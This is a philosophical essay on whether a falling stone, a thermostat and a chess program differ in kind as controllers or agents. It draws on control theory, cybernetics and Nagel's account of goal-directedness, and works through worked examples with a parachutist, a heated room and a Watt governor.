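# Is an algorithm a controller if gravity is not? Where to draw the line for machine agency

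## What is the argument, and what do "control" and "agency" mean in it?

To control something is, roughly, to bring it into a certain state or keep it there. To be an agent is to act, rather than merely have things happen to you. Engineers readily say that thermostats and autopilots control things, while philosophers have mostly reserved "agent" for people and some other animals. Computer programs don't fit either usage well. A program that lands an aircraft or wins at chess seems to be doing something, but each of its steps follows from its instructions and the physics of the chip, much as a stone's fall follows from gravity. Control theory, the philosophy of action and mind, and the debate about free will all bear on whether there is a principled difference between the program and the stone.

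Three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, used in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), make the question concrete: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. A stone dropped from two metres above the ground lands about 0.64 seconds later. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch and the heater comes on; as the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the contact. A classic chess program lists the legal moves, works through the possible replies to some depth, scores the resulting positions and outputs the move with the best score. It runs an algorithm, which is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out.

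In the second case, engineers call the thermostat the controller, the part that steers, and the heated room the plant, the process it steers. The set point is the value the controller is set to maintain, here the temperature on the dial, say 20 °C. Feedback is the use of a measured result to adjust the action that produces it. Here, warmth from the heater bends the strip that switches the heater off. A controller need not be a computer. *The Controller*, a page from an online engineering course, defines it as the place where the control algorithm runs and counts a bimetal strip as an example, on the grounds that the hardware matters much less than how a device turns changes in its input into changes in its output.

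The roles are less clear in the stone example. If anything corresponds to the thermostat, it is the Earth's gravity, and the stone corresponds to the room. But when people ask about agency, they usually ask whether the stone is an agent. It is easy to confuse gravity's role with the stone's, and an answer about one does not settle the other, because gravity might control the stone even though the stone does nothing.

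### The parity argument

Orseau and colleagues start from the observation that physics gives a mechanical description of agents and of everything else, and ask what the difference is. The parity argument turns their question into a challenge. Anyone who treats a falling body and a programmed algorithm differently must state a principled difference between them. In steps:

1. A falling stone, a thermostat and a chess program each do what their make-up, their surroundings and the laws of nature dictate.
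2. Anyone who counts one of them as a controller and another as a non-controller owes a relevant difference between the two.
3. The differences that come to mind, such as the number of parts or the range of responses, are matters of degree.
4. A difference of degree divides controllers from the rest only at some threshold, a point at which a system becomes sophisticated enough to count.
5. So until someone states such a threshold and defends it, all three are controllers or none is.

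The same steps go through with "agent" in place of "controller".

Premise 1 does not require determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time fixes every later state. If some events happen by chance, the laws fix the chances for stones and chips alike. The premise also covers people. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's description of a human being as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism, with no further ingredient. List concludes that anyone who grants free will to people despite what they are made of cannot deny it to an AI system merely because the system is mechanical underneath. The quickest reply to the parity argument, that a program is "only" following its instructions, therefore fails, because neurons are "only" following chemistry in the same sense.

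The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that people have looked for a difference in kind and found only differences of degree. A single good candidate for a difference in kind would refute it. Premise 4 can also be doubted, since people use words like "tall" and "bald" perfectly well without a stated cut-off. The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because it leaves open whether gravity controls anything and requires only that the verdicts on the three cases be consistent.

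One response is to accept that all three are controllers. The word then no longer distinguishes anything, and an engineer who wants to say what a thermostat adds to a cold room will need a new one. Still, some theorists would rather follow a criterion down to very simple systems than patch it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper on which systems have conscious experience, concedes that any theory built on causation, feedback or self-maintenance risks including thermostats and bacteria. It rejects adding a complexity threshold solely to keep them out, and accepts that a bacterium or an engineered controller that truly met its conditions would have a minimal form of experience. An ordinary thermostat does not meet them, the paper argues, because it can be swapped for an equivalent unit and the whole control relation carries on, with no accumulated history interrupted.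 Even if the theory is wrong, this is the type of reason premise 2 requires, unlike a threshold chosen because it excludes the embarrassing cases.

Another response is that none of the three is a controller. This is easy to say of stones and thermostats, but premise 1 covers people too. List describes sceptics about free will who accept this consequence and hold that an ordinary choice is no more under a person's control than a reflex. List objects that economics, history, law and everyday psychology all explain what people do by their choices, and that without agents these fields would have to explain human conduct as physicists explain the diffusion of heat. This objection shows how much the sceptic must give up, but not that the sceptic is wrong.

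The remaining responses distinguish the program from the stone. Some writers deny premise 3 and name a difference in kind. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), a paper on regulation by software, proposes that control requires a reference and a direction. The reference is a point or region among the system's possible states, and the direction is either to reach it or to avoid it. The thermostat's reference is 20 °C, and its direction is to reach it. It is hard to say what the reference or direction would be in a gravitational field.

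Others accept that the difference is one of degree and defend that view. In *Agency as Internal Control*, the philosopher Babcock and the biologist McShea argue that agency grows with the layers of structure inside a system through which larger parts direct smaller ones. They rank a falling rock as negligibly an agent because it controls no part of itself, a bacterium that drives its own flagellum (the filament it swims with) as an agent to some degree, and a dung beetle as more of one. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, also treats control as a matter of degree. Whenever people speak of control as yes-or-no, Kelley adds, they presuppose some threshold of sufficient control, which can be lower in one context than in another. If Kelley is right, premise 4 makes a fair demand, but no single number will satisfy it.

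### Weak and strong control

How strong the argument looks depends a good deal on what "control" means, and the word is unusually loose. In a post on the concept, tsvibt (2022) lists dozens of related words, from "cause" and "influence" to "steer" and "govern". *The contours of control*, a paper in the philosophy of action, opens with the complaint that no general account of control exists, because theorists tend to define some special form, such as managerial or cognitive control, while working on another topic. Two senses matter most for the parity argument.

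In the weak sense, A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. Babcock and McShea adopt this sense from Dennett, who in 1984 attributed it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner studied how the consequences of behaviour shape later behaviour, and was willing to speak of "total control" over it. *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* notes that some of Skinner's successors prefer "influence", which is perhaps a better name for such a weak relation.

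Gravity easily passes the weak test, because each strength of gravity gives a corresponding fall time. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the stone would take nearly 1.6 seconds to fall the same two metres. Babcock and McShea say that external fields completely control the rock.

Even so, weak control is more than causation. Babcock and McShea retell Dennett's example of a person throwing a pair of dice. In a deterministic world, the thrower's nerve signals, muscle force and hand angle determine how the dice land, yet the thrower has no control over the result. The weak definition can exclude this case only through the word "reliably". A difference in the wrist too small to feel can turn a two into a five, so no steady pattern links what the thrower varies to what the dice show. There is such a pattern between gravity and the stone. Few people would expect a definition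 of control to imply that gravity controls the stone but the thrower does not control the dice, as this one does.

Dennett (2019) says in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* that causation and control are not the same thing, and supports this with remote control and ballistic trajectories. (The same distinction lies behind Dennett's claim that the past does not control us.) Someone who fires a bullet causes its whole flight, but once it has left the barrel nobody can correct for a gust of wind or a target that steps aside. The pilot of a radio-controlled plane can make such corrections until it lands. Kelley counts a frog's strike at a fly, a point-and-shoot movement, as controlled, and on Kelley's account a movement can be controlled because a different aim would have produced a different movement. By that standard, a good shooter controls where the bullet is sent, even though nobody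 controls it in flight.

In the strong sense, A controls B if A, like the pilot, uses information about B to steer B towards a state that A is set to bring about. A one-line program that switches a heater on when the temperature is below 20 °C and off otherwise passes the weak test, because changing 20 to 22 makes the room warmer. It also appears to pass the strong test, since its input is a measurement of the room and its output moves the room towards 20 °C. A bimetal strip does the same without a program, so the strong test does not simply favour software over the rest of nature. The chess program passes with a qualification. Its moves depend on the current position and tend towards checkmate, but the opponent makes every second move, so the program can steer competently and still lose to a better player.

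Gravity seems to fail the strong definition, because no part of the field represents where the stone ought to be, and no measurement of the stone adjusts the pull to get it there. But a defender of parity can reply that the pull does depend on where the stone is, since it grows as the stone comes nearer to the Earth's centre. If the bending of a metal strip counts as using information about the room, the defender can ask why this dependence does not count as using information about the stone. And if a strip can be "set" to bring about 20 °C, the defender may also ask why the field cannot be described as set to bring about contact with the ground. The strong definition gives the natural verdict on all three cases, but it relies on the terms "uses information" and "set to", which themselves need defending.

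Some definitions are stricter still. Kelley says that a controller must have an aim and achieve it other than by luck, and that the success must be attributable to the controller. A driver who knocks the steering wheel while waving to a friend moves the wheel but doesn't control it, because the driver had no aim of moving it. Kelley quotes Dennett's view that a controller needs desires, or something "like" desires, about the states of the thing it controls, and leaves open whether a heating system has any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and then to achieve them reliably. By that definition, the person who turns the dial controls the temperature, and the thermostat is the means of doing so.

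The parity argument has to use one of these senses throughout. In the weak sense, "all three are controllers" is true and hardly worth disputing, because it means only that some things vary dependably with others. In the strong sense, the claim would be startling, but premise 3 is in doubt because using information to steer towards a set state looks like a difference in kind. The argument proves nothing in either sense if it relies on the weak one to be plausible and the strong one to be interesting.

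### Controller, agent, moral agent

People who argue about thermostats and chess programs often treat three questions as one: whether the thing is a controller, whether it is an agent, and whether it has any moral standing. Each may have its own threshold, so something that meets one may not meet the next.

Agency appears to require control. *The contours of control* states as a necessary truth that whatever can exercise no control over anything is not an agent. It does not follow that everything that exercises control is an agent, and the thermostat is the standard example. A thermostat is goal-directed in the sense that it tends to reach or keep an end state from various starting points and despite disturbances, whether or not anyone intends this. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that it still fails the proposed minimum for agenthood, because it compares the temperature with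 the set point but cannot appraise whether what it measures is significant. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reaches a similar verdict, partly because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. A defender of parity will want to know what justifies that intuition. The paper does offer a reason, that a thermostat merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives.

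Accounts of agency differ so much that calling something an agent conveys little unless the account is specified. In one of the broad senses that Kelley lists, to act is to cause a change, so acid acts on the metal it eats away and, by extension, a stone acts on the window it breaks. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes biologists who equate agency with self-maintenance and AI researchers who extend it to thermostats, but uses neither definition and instead requires an agent to deliberate. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* distinguishes control systems from agents by where their goals come from. Designers or natural selection fix a control system's goals, whereas people take an agent to generate its own. List requires goal-directed action based on states such as beliefs and desires, and tests for it with a version of Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of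 predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A falling stone is an agent only on the first of these accounts.

Moral standing also comes in two kinds. A moral agent can have duties and deserve blame. An object of moral concern is something whose treatment matters for its own sake, such as a newborn baby, even if it has no duties and can't be blamed. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* ties moral agency to a demanding kind of control, the general ability to form and revise one's goals in light of moral understanding and act accordingly. List also cites Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in 2004 that something could be a moral agent without free will or mental states. Moral concern may not depend on either account of moral agency. If it depends on having experiences, the minimal subjects that *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for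 a Mind* allows for would qualify even without language, concepts or the capacity for duty. Passing the strong test for control, by contrast, does not by itself make a thermostat an object of moral concern.

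## Does feedback separate a thermostat from a falling body?

The strong sense of control relies on two phrases, "uses information" and "set to", which a defender of parity can stretch to cover a gravitational field. Feedback seems to give both a definite meaning. *Physical AI* (2026), an engineering overview, treats proportional control as the simplest case. The controller's output is the error (the target minus the measured value) multiplied by a fixed number, the gain. A heater controlled this way has a target and responds to how far the temperature is from it, while a falling stone, at first sight, does neither.

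### The 1943 proposal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, treated feedback as the defining feature of purposeful behaviour in its full sense. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

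The essay counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way, so that the remaining error governs what the object does next. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition, so it isn't purposeful. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can just as well be fired at random. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in itself. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but lacks feedback, because it ends before any signal from the fly could correct it.

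Rosenblueth and colleagues insisted that none of this conflicts with determinism. A homing torpedo obeys physical law as strictly as a bullet does. So on their proposal, the first premise of the parity argument is true, but the third, that stones and machines differ only in degree, is false.

Their scheme excludes the falling stone at the energy step, before it considers feedback, but that step is unreliable. It classes a soaring bird as passive, like a thrown stone, because the bird uses energy that stays outside it. A bimetal strip that switches mains electricity does the same, so on a strict reading the thermostat is passive too. The thermostat system becomes active if its boundary is redrawn to include a boiler and fuel tank. But the stone also becomes part of an active system if the boundary includes the Earth, since the Earth and the raised stone together store the energy that the fall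 releases. The case for a line between them therefore has to rest on feedback.

### A parachutist and a heater

A stone dropped from two metres lands before air resistance has much effect. A parachutist is a better test. Gravity pulls down with a constant force mg, where m is the parachutist's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose that drag pushes up with a force bv, proportional to the speed v. (For a real canopy, drag grows more nearly with the square of the speed, which changes the numbers but not the argument.) Newton's second law gives m dv/dt = mg − bv, or, rearranged:

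dv/dt = −(b/m)(v − mg/b)

With m = 80 kg and b = 160 kg/s, the steady speed mg/b is 4.9 m/s. The bracket is the gap between the actual speed and the steady speed, and the minus sign means the gap always shrinks. The time constant, m/b, is 0.5 seconds, so every half-second the gap shrinks to about 37 per cent of its previous size. If a gust leaves the parachutist falling at 8 m/s, the speed returns to about 5.1 m/s within 1.5 seconds.

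Now take a room with a proportional heater. The set point is 20 °C, the gain is 900 watts per degree of error, the room loses 100 watts for each degree by which it is warmer than outside, and it is 0 °C outside. If C is the room's heat capacity and T its temperature, then C dT/dt = 900(20 − T) − 100T. Rearranged, this is:

dT/dt = −(1,000/C)(T − 18)

The room settles at 18 °C, two degrees below the 20 °C target. A proportional heater gives out heat only while there is an error, and with a two-degree error it gives out 1,800 watts, exactly what the room loses at 18 °C.

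The two equations are the same except for their letters and numbers. In each, the system returns to a particular value, and the correction is proportional to its distance from that value. If feedback means that an error determines the change, then the parachutist's fall involves feedback too.

More formal definitions don't separate a thermostat from a falling body either. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "good set" of states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 °C. A system is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of states that the system, once in it, never leaves. For the parachutist, let the good set be speeds between 4 and 6 m/s. Any speed in that range moves towards 4.9 m/s and stays in the range, so the parachutist qualifies. Virgo and colleagues point out that even a doorstop qualifies,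 though trivially. They also note that, apart from a modelling convention, their definition treats agent and environment alike, so it can't determine which of the two is the regulator.

According to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), disturbances accumulate in a system without feedback unless the plant is "intrinsically stable", which is the engineers' term for cases like the parachutist's. The term fits, but it only renames the problem. A defender of parity can reply that an intrinsically stable plant already has the feedback inside it.

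The equation does at least show where in the fall to look for a controller. Gravity pulls with the same 785 newtons at every speed, so all the correction comes from drag. If anything in the fall is a controller, it is the canopy. A room whose heater has jammed on at 1,800 watts is similar. It obeys C dT/dt = 1,800 − 100T, and it also settles at 18 °C. The jammed heater corresponds to gravity, and the leaking walls correspond to drag.

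### When a parameter changes

The disturbances so far have been temporary, but a system can also change permanently. If a torn canopy halves b, the parachutist's steady speed doubles to 9.8 m/s and stays there. If a window left open doubles the room's heat loss to 200 watts per degree, the temperature falls to about 16.4 °C with the proportional heater and to 9 °C with the jammed one.

The proportional heater differs from the parachutist in resisting the change, but how well it resists depends on its gain, and there is no particular gain at which control begins. With a gain of 9,900 watts per degree, the same open window would move the room only from 19.8 to 19.6 °C, while with a very low gain the heater would hardly resist at all.

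Such resistance doesn't need a controller in the ordinary sense either. If a hut's stone floor sits on a large warm spring at 20 °C and conducts 900 watts for each degree of difference between the spring and the hut, the heat flowing in is 900(20 − T), the same as with the heater. The hut therefore reacts to an open window in exactly the same way. In *Intuition and importance of feedback control through laboratory experiences*, Munoz-Vazquez (2025) likewise observes that proportional control of a motor-driven pendulum's angle gives mathematically the same motion as a spring fixed at the target angle.

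Integral action is a stronger candidate. The controller adds up past error and supplies heat in proportion to the total. The total keeps growing while the room is below 20 °C and stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room can settle only at 20 °C. With the window shut, the error falls to zero once the total supplies 2,000 watts. With the window open, the total climbs until it supplies 4,000 watts, and the room returns to 20 °C without the controller needing a separate input for the window. But a heater limited to 3,000 watts would leave the room at 15 °C with the window open, no matter how large the total grew, and Munoz-Vazquez notes that integral action can make a system less stable while it is settling.

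In the pendulum exercise, gravity is the disturbance, acting on a 200-gram weight on a 20-centimetre rod. Under proportional control with a gain of 2 newton-metres per radian, a rod set to stay horizontal sags about 11 degrees, because the controller produces the torque to hold up the weight only when there is an error. Adding integral action removes the sag.

A proportional controller always leaves some error against a steady load, while an integral controller leaves none. This looks like a difference in kind. The parachutist's speed doubles when the drag coefficient b halves, so a falling parachutist seems not to count as a controller.

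That verdict depends on treating speed, rather than drag, as the regulated quantity. In steady fall, drag is 785 newtons, equal to the parachutist's weight. When the canopy tears, drag drops to half that, the parachutist speeds up, and drag climbs back to exactly 785 newtons. The speed gained is the running total of past differences between weight and drag, divided by the mass. So the parachutist has integral action with respect to drag, which removes the error completely. A lake's outflow behaves the same way. If a rockfall narrows the outlet, the lake rises until as much water leaves as enters, and its level reflects the running total of past differences between inflow and outflow.

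An engineer can fairly object that these cases are too easy. At a steady speed the forces must balance, and at a steady level the lake must lose as much water as it gains, so the "correction" follows from Newton's second law or the conservation of water. No such law makes a room return to 20 °C. Something has to add up temperature errors specifically, and rooms don't ordinarily do that. I think this objection is mostly right, but it changes the test, because we now have to ask why the system accumulates this error and not some other.

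Systems that nobody designed can pass even this stricter test. *Dynamic compensation and homeostasis* (2018) links integral control to what biologists call exact adaptation, in which a response returns to its old level after a lasting change in conditions. The bacterium *E. coli* is the textbook example. When the concentration of an attractive nutrient rises everywhere around it, it tumbles less often for a while and then returns to its earlier rate. Natural selection might count as a kind of designer, but the Earth's climate is a rough example without even that. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and the weathering of rock removes it, faster when the planet is warmer. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air therefore rises or falls until weathering removes it as fast as volcanoes add it. If weathering depended on temperature alone, the planet would return to its old temperature after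 the sun brightened. But weathering also depends on rainfall and on carbon dioxide itself, so the correction is only partial, and it takes hundreds of thousands of years.

### Sensors, weak signals and set points

Engineers look for signs of control besides the equation, and the most promising is a separate sensor. Bich and Bechtel (2026), in *Autonomy and Heterarchy*, say that control in organisms involves mechanisms that make or respond to measurements and then adjust other mechanisms. Clarke, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Control across scales*, describe sensors as closing the loop between a system and its controller, as in cruise control or the knee-jerk reflex. They contrast this with the springiness of human limbs, which steadies a moving body without any control signals.

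You can test for a separate sensor by trying to make it give a false reading. If you hold a candle under the thermostat's metal strip, the heater stays off while the room freezes. If you enter an opponent's move wrongly, a chess program finds a good reply to a position that isn't on the board. The parachutist's drag can't go wrong in this way, because it responds directly to the motion through the air, not to a reading of it. *Physical AI* distinguishes disturbances, which act on the plant, from measurement noise, which corrupts the information that reaches the controller. A gust is a disturbance to the parachutist, but nothing in the fall corresponds to measurement noise.

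In a loop with a separate sensor and its own power supply, a correction that arrives late or is too strong can also make the system overshoot, correct too hard the other way, and swing more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because the hand shakes harder as it nears the mouth. Drag can't build up a swing like that, because it acts at once and only takes energy out of the motion relative to the air.

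The sensor test therefore distinguishes the thermostat from the parachutist in kind, and it explains "uses information" better than the equation did. But it excludes some things that engineers call controllers. Clarke and colleagues count traffic lights and lawn sprinklers as controllers, the simplest of which run through a fixed sequence and measure nothing.

A second mark is a signal that carries little energy. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early paper on cybernetics, treats energy as irrelevant and describes information as travelling round the loop. The strip in a thermostat needs only a tiny amount of heat to bend, yet it switches 1,800 watts. For the parachutist, drag would have to be both signal and correction, and at 4.9 m/s it dissipates about 3,800 watts. But a weak trigger is not enough for control, since a skier's shout or a falling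 pebble may release an avalanche without steering it.

The third mark is a set point that a person or another part of the system can change without changing anything else. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 °C changes the target but not the heater, the walls or the gain. Putting a minus sign in front of a chess program's score makes it play to lose instead of to win. *A Recapitulation of the Theory* credits the same idea to the study of homeostasis, the body's maintenance of steady internal conditions, where demands on the body can alter the value it maintains. Baltieri's (2023) lecture slides, *Defining agency*, place control theory under the heading "Agents, maybe?", between physics, which has no agents, and robotics. In this scheme, control theory adds to physical law the inputs and parameters for steering a system towards a goal.

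The parachutist comes surprisingly close to passing this test. Changing b or m alters both the steady speed and the time constant, but changing g alters only the steady speed, since the time constant m/b doesn't contain it. A light balloon that lifts with 400 newtons has nearly the same effect as reducing g, and lowers the steady speed to 2.4 m/s. But this change takes a large force, because the balloon has to carry half the load, while a finger turning a thermostat's dial carries none of it. The second and third marks therefore work better as a joint test than separately.

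James Watt's governor, which he and Matthew Boulton introduced for the steam engine in the late eighteenth century, meets all three. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. As it speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. *Feedback Control as a Framework for Understanding Tradeoffs in Biology* (2014) describes the governor as a physical mechanism that senses the engine's output and influences its input of steam. An operator can adjust the linkage to choose a different speed. The balls use little power compared with the engine. If the belt that drives them snaps, they drop as they would if the engine had slowed, so the valve opens wide and the engine races.

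Yet the governor depends on the weight of its balls. With arms 30 centimetres long, the balls hang at 45 degrees from the vertical when they turn about 65 times a minute. On the Moon, they would hang at that angle at only 26 turns a minute. The governor compares the engine's speed with a standard set by gravity, so a gravitational field can be part of a controller without being one. Like the proportional heater, the governor also leaves an error. Under a heavier load, the valve must open wider, so the balls must hang lower, and at 40 degrees the engine turns only 62 times a minute. If control required integral action, this well-known controller would not count as one.

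Satellites that gravity keeps upright give the opposite result. Gravity pulls slightly harder on the end of a long satellite that is nearer the Earth. Across 20 metres in a low orbit, the difference is only about six millionths of the pull itself, but it turns the satellite until its long axis points at the Earth. A thin satellite on a 90-minute orbit would swing back and forth about that direction roughly every 52 minutes, so engineers add a damper to stop it. They call this passive attitude control, though it has no separate sensor, no weak signal and no way to set the direction, and the satellite is just as stable upside down. The same kind of torque keeps one face of the Moon towards the Earth, with friction from tides in the Moon's interior as the damper. If gravity controls the satellite but not the Moon, the difference must lie in something other than the mechanism, most obviously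 that engineers chose the satellite's shape for this purpose.

### Control without sensing

The control theorist Jan Willems thought that engineers should take such devices seriously as controllers. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, works through the spring-and-damper mechanism that shuts a door. The door is naturally the plant and the closer the controller. If M is the door's mass, m the mass of the moving parts in the closer, θ the opening angle, F the force from the closer and P the push of someone's hand, then, with distances scaled to keep the equations simple:

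door: M d²θ/dt² = F + P

closer: F = −(m d²θ/dt² + d dθ/dt + kθ)

Here k is the stiffness of the spring and d is the strength of the damper. We can read the second equation as a control law that takes in the angle and puts out a force, but it would be a strange one because it depends on the angle's second derivative. Engineers avoid differentiating measurements twice because that greatly amplifies noise. The door-closer doesn't have this problem because it measures nothing. Physically, force acts on both the door and the closer, and both move in response. To describe the closer as sensing and acting, we have to treat the force as a cause in the door and an effect in the closer.

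Willems therefore drops the requirement that a controller sense and act, and treats control as interconnection. Each system has a behaviour, the set of all histories its laws allow. When two systems are joined, only the histories that both allow remain. For example, adding a closer to a door that can swing in many ways leaves it able only to swing shut, unless someone pushes it. *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) summarises control in this view as restricting the behaviour of the plant by connecting it to a controller. Sensing and acting remain an important special case. Willems also grants that logic devices have a direction, since forcing a voltage onto the output of an amplifier does not produce the matching voltage at its input.

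On this view a parachute is a controller. The laws of motion allow a body to fall at all sorts of speeds, depending on the force that acts on it. The canopy allows only those motions in which the force is b times the speed. Under both restrictions, the speed of the fall approaches 4.9 m/s. But the air around a stone restricts its fall in the same way, and the mathematics is symmetrical, so the stone restricts the air as well. Willems keeps the distinction between plant and controller but says that only the history of the whole system can justify it, and that it becomes evident once we know how the combined system came into existence as a purposeful one.

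That gives an answer for the stone, but it makes control depend on where a device came from. A carpenter may hang a gate at a slight tilt so that its weight swings it shut. A neighbour's gate may have sagged over the years and now swings shut too. Exactly the same equation can describe both gates, but only the first has a controller in Willems's sense. Someone who thinks control depends only on what a device does now will find this hard to accept.

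Raginsky (2023), in *Biological Autonomy*, uses Willems's approach to ask what makes an organism, which has a history but no designer, autonomous. One tradition, begun by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, emphasises that the processes in an organism sustain one another, and contrasts this with the cybernetic picture of inputs, outputs and feedback. Raginsky argues that Willems's idea of control as interconnection suits organisms better than the cybernetic picture because it doesn't decide in advance which variables are inputs and which are outputs. Babcock and McShea, who use the weak sense of control, mention this more liberal conception as worth exploring.

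The post *Image of Control (II)* gives the example of blood vessels, which carry blood where it is needed far faster than it would get there by sloshing around the body. They do this through ordinary fluid dynamics, without processing any signals. Genes help to build the vessels, but the post argues that this doesn't make the vessels' operation a program, any more than using a program in a factory turns its products into computers. A riverbed also channels water, so if channelling alone made the vessels controllers, riverbeds would be controllers too. If Willems is right, the difference lies in how the vessels came to be part of a purposeful system. Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to explain purpose through feedback, whereas Willems needs some prior understanding of purpose to say which part is the controller.

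## Does a falling body have a goal?

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers and biologists hoped to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a purpose. Tugby (2024) points out in *Teleology* that this approach is attractive partly because an observer can test for a goal by putting a system in different situations and watching where it ends up, without first knowing how it works or what its parts are for.

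The tests are for two properties, persistence and plasticity, which Babcock and McShea take from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to find that path from many different starting points. A dung beetle moving its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it, has both. It holds its course over stones and through grass, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* includes the biologist E. S. Russell's rule expressing much the same idea: the end varies less than the means of reaching it.

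Nagel's formal version describes a system by the states of its parts. Suppose a change in one part or in the surroundings would take the system out of its goal state if everything else stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if its other parts then change in a way that keeps it in the goal state or brings it back. For example, a heated room might have a goal state of 19 to 21 °C. If someone opens a window and the heater still runs for only ten minutes an hour, the room cools below 19 °C. With a working thermostat, the heater runs for longer and the room stays in range.

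Whether a falling stone passes depends on where its path is supposed to end. If the end is a mark on the ground two metres below, the stone is not persistent. A knock at the start that gives it a sideways speed of one metre per second makes it land 64 centimetres from the mark, and nothing in the fall corrects the error. If the end is anywhere on the ground, the stone gets there from any height and despite any ordinary gust. Babcock and McShea's example of a rock falling in a well is an easier case because the walls keep the rock in the shaft.

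A ledge halfway down would stop the rock for good, whereas a beetle walks around an obstacle. Tugby describes persistence in roughly these terms, as taking another causal route when the first is blocked. The thermostat has no other way to warm the room if someone cuts the wire to the heater. Mammals have more than one way to regulate the water in their blood, since their kidneys can remove more of it or their muscles can release more. If goal-directedness requires an alternative route, neither the thermostat nor the rock is goal-directed.

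### The marble in the bowl

On the looser reading of the tests, far too many things qualify as goal-directed. A marble placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and returns there if pushed. A pendulum disturbed by a gust swings less and less until it settles at its lowest point. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because nearly everything that settles into an equilibrium is both persistent and plastic. Nagel accepted that some further condition was necessary, since a concept that applied to almost every process would be superfluous.

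The pendulum example goes back to the philosopher Richard Taylor, an early critic of the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Taylor thought their definitions were too broad, starting with the definition of behavior. A boulder in a stream would count as behaving, because, as Taylor (1950) notes in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, their definition includes an object that stays perfectly still while others move around it.

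In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the essay, but they kept their position. According to Tugby, they were content to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagine a car chasing a man down a road to run him over, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a set of sensors and controls is steering. This is a fair point about behaviour, since the car may follow the same track either way. But it also implies that a compass needle swinging back to north has a goal for the same reason the car does.

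That consequence seems easier to accept if goals come in degrees. Nagel held that a system is more goal-directed the wider the range of changes it can make up for, and Tugby asks why the marble shouldn't count as goal-directed to a low degree. But the ranges have no common scale. In a bowl five centimetres deep, a rolling marble goes over the rim if a push gives it a speed of more than about 0.84 metres per second. In a room that loses 100 watts per degree, a 3,000-watt heater can hold 20 °C until the outside temperature drops below −10 °C. It is hard to see what would make one of these ranges wider than the other. The rock in the well is more persistent than the marble, because only a push that sends it out of the top can keep it from the bottom. So if the rock has only a minimal goal, the reason can't be that it makes up for a narrow range of changes.

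Taylor also raised the problem of goals that a system never reaches. A homing missile that follows a decoy still has the aircraft as its goal, even though it ends up at the decoy. One reply is that, without the decoy, the missile would have hit the aircraft. Tugby doubts that what would have happened always matches the goal. A dog trapped in a cave may paw at the door to get out, then feel the cold when the door opens and stay where it is. A simpler problem is that the rock on the ledge would have reached the bottom if the ledge had not been there, so the reply supports attributing a goal to the rock as much as to the missile.

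### Nagel's independent variables

In "Teleology Revisited", two lectures given at Columbia University in 1977, Nagel remedies this by also requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of one another. As Bedau quotes it, any value of one variable must, within certain limits, be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

The obvious variables for a pendulum are how far the bob has swung and how strongly gravity pulls it back. If the bob has mass m and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the pull along its arc is mg sin θ. For a half-kilogram bob, that is 0.85 newtons at 10 degrees and 1.68 newtons at 20 degrees. Because the angle determines the pull, the variables are not independent, and the pendulum fails the test.

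For a thermostat, the variables are the room's temperature and the heater's output. If the metal strip is disconnected, the heater can be on or off at either 15 °C or 25 °C, because no law of nature links the two variables. When the strip is reconnected, the heater runs only when the room is cold. The thermostat passes because the link between its variables comes from the wiring. Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, whose arms can spread to any angle at any engine speed when it is disconnected from the engine.

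This condition separates cases that the feedback equations could not. The room with the proportional heater meets it. The parachutist does not, because drag depends on speed by physical law. The hut on a warm spring also fails to meet it, because the flow of heat into the hut follows from the difference in temperature.

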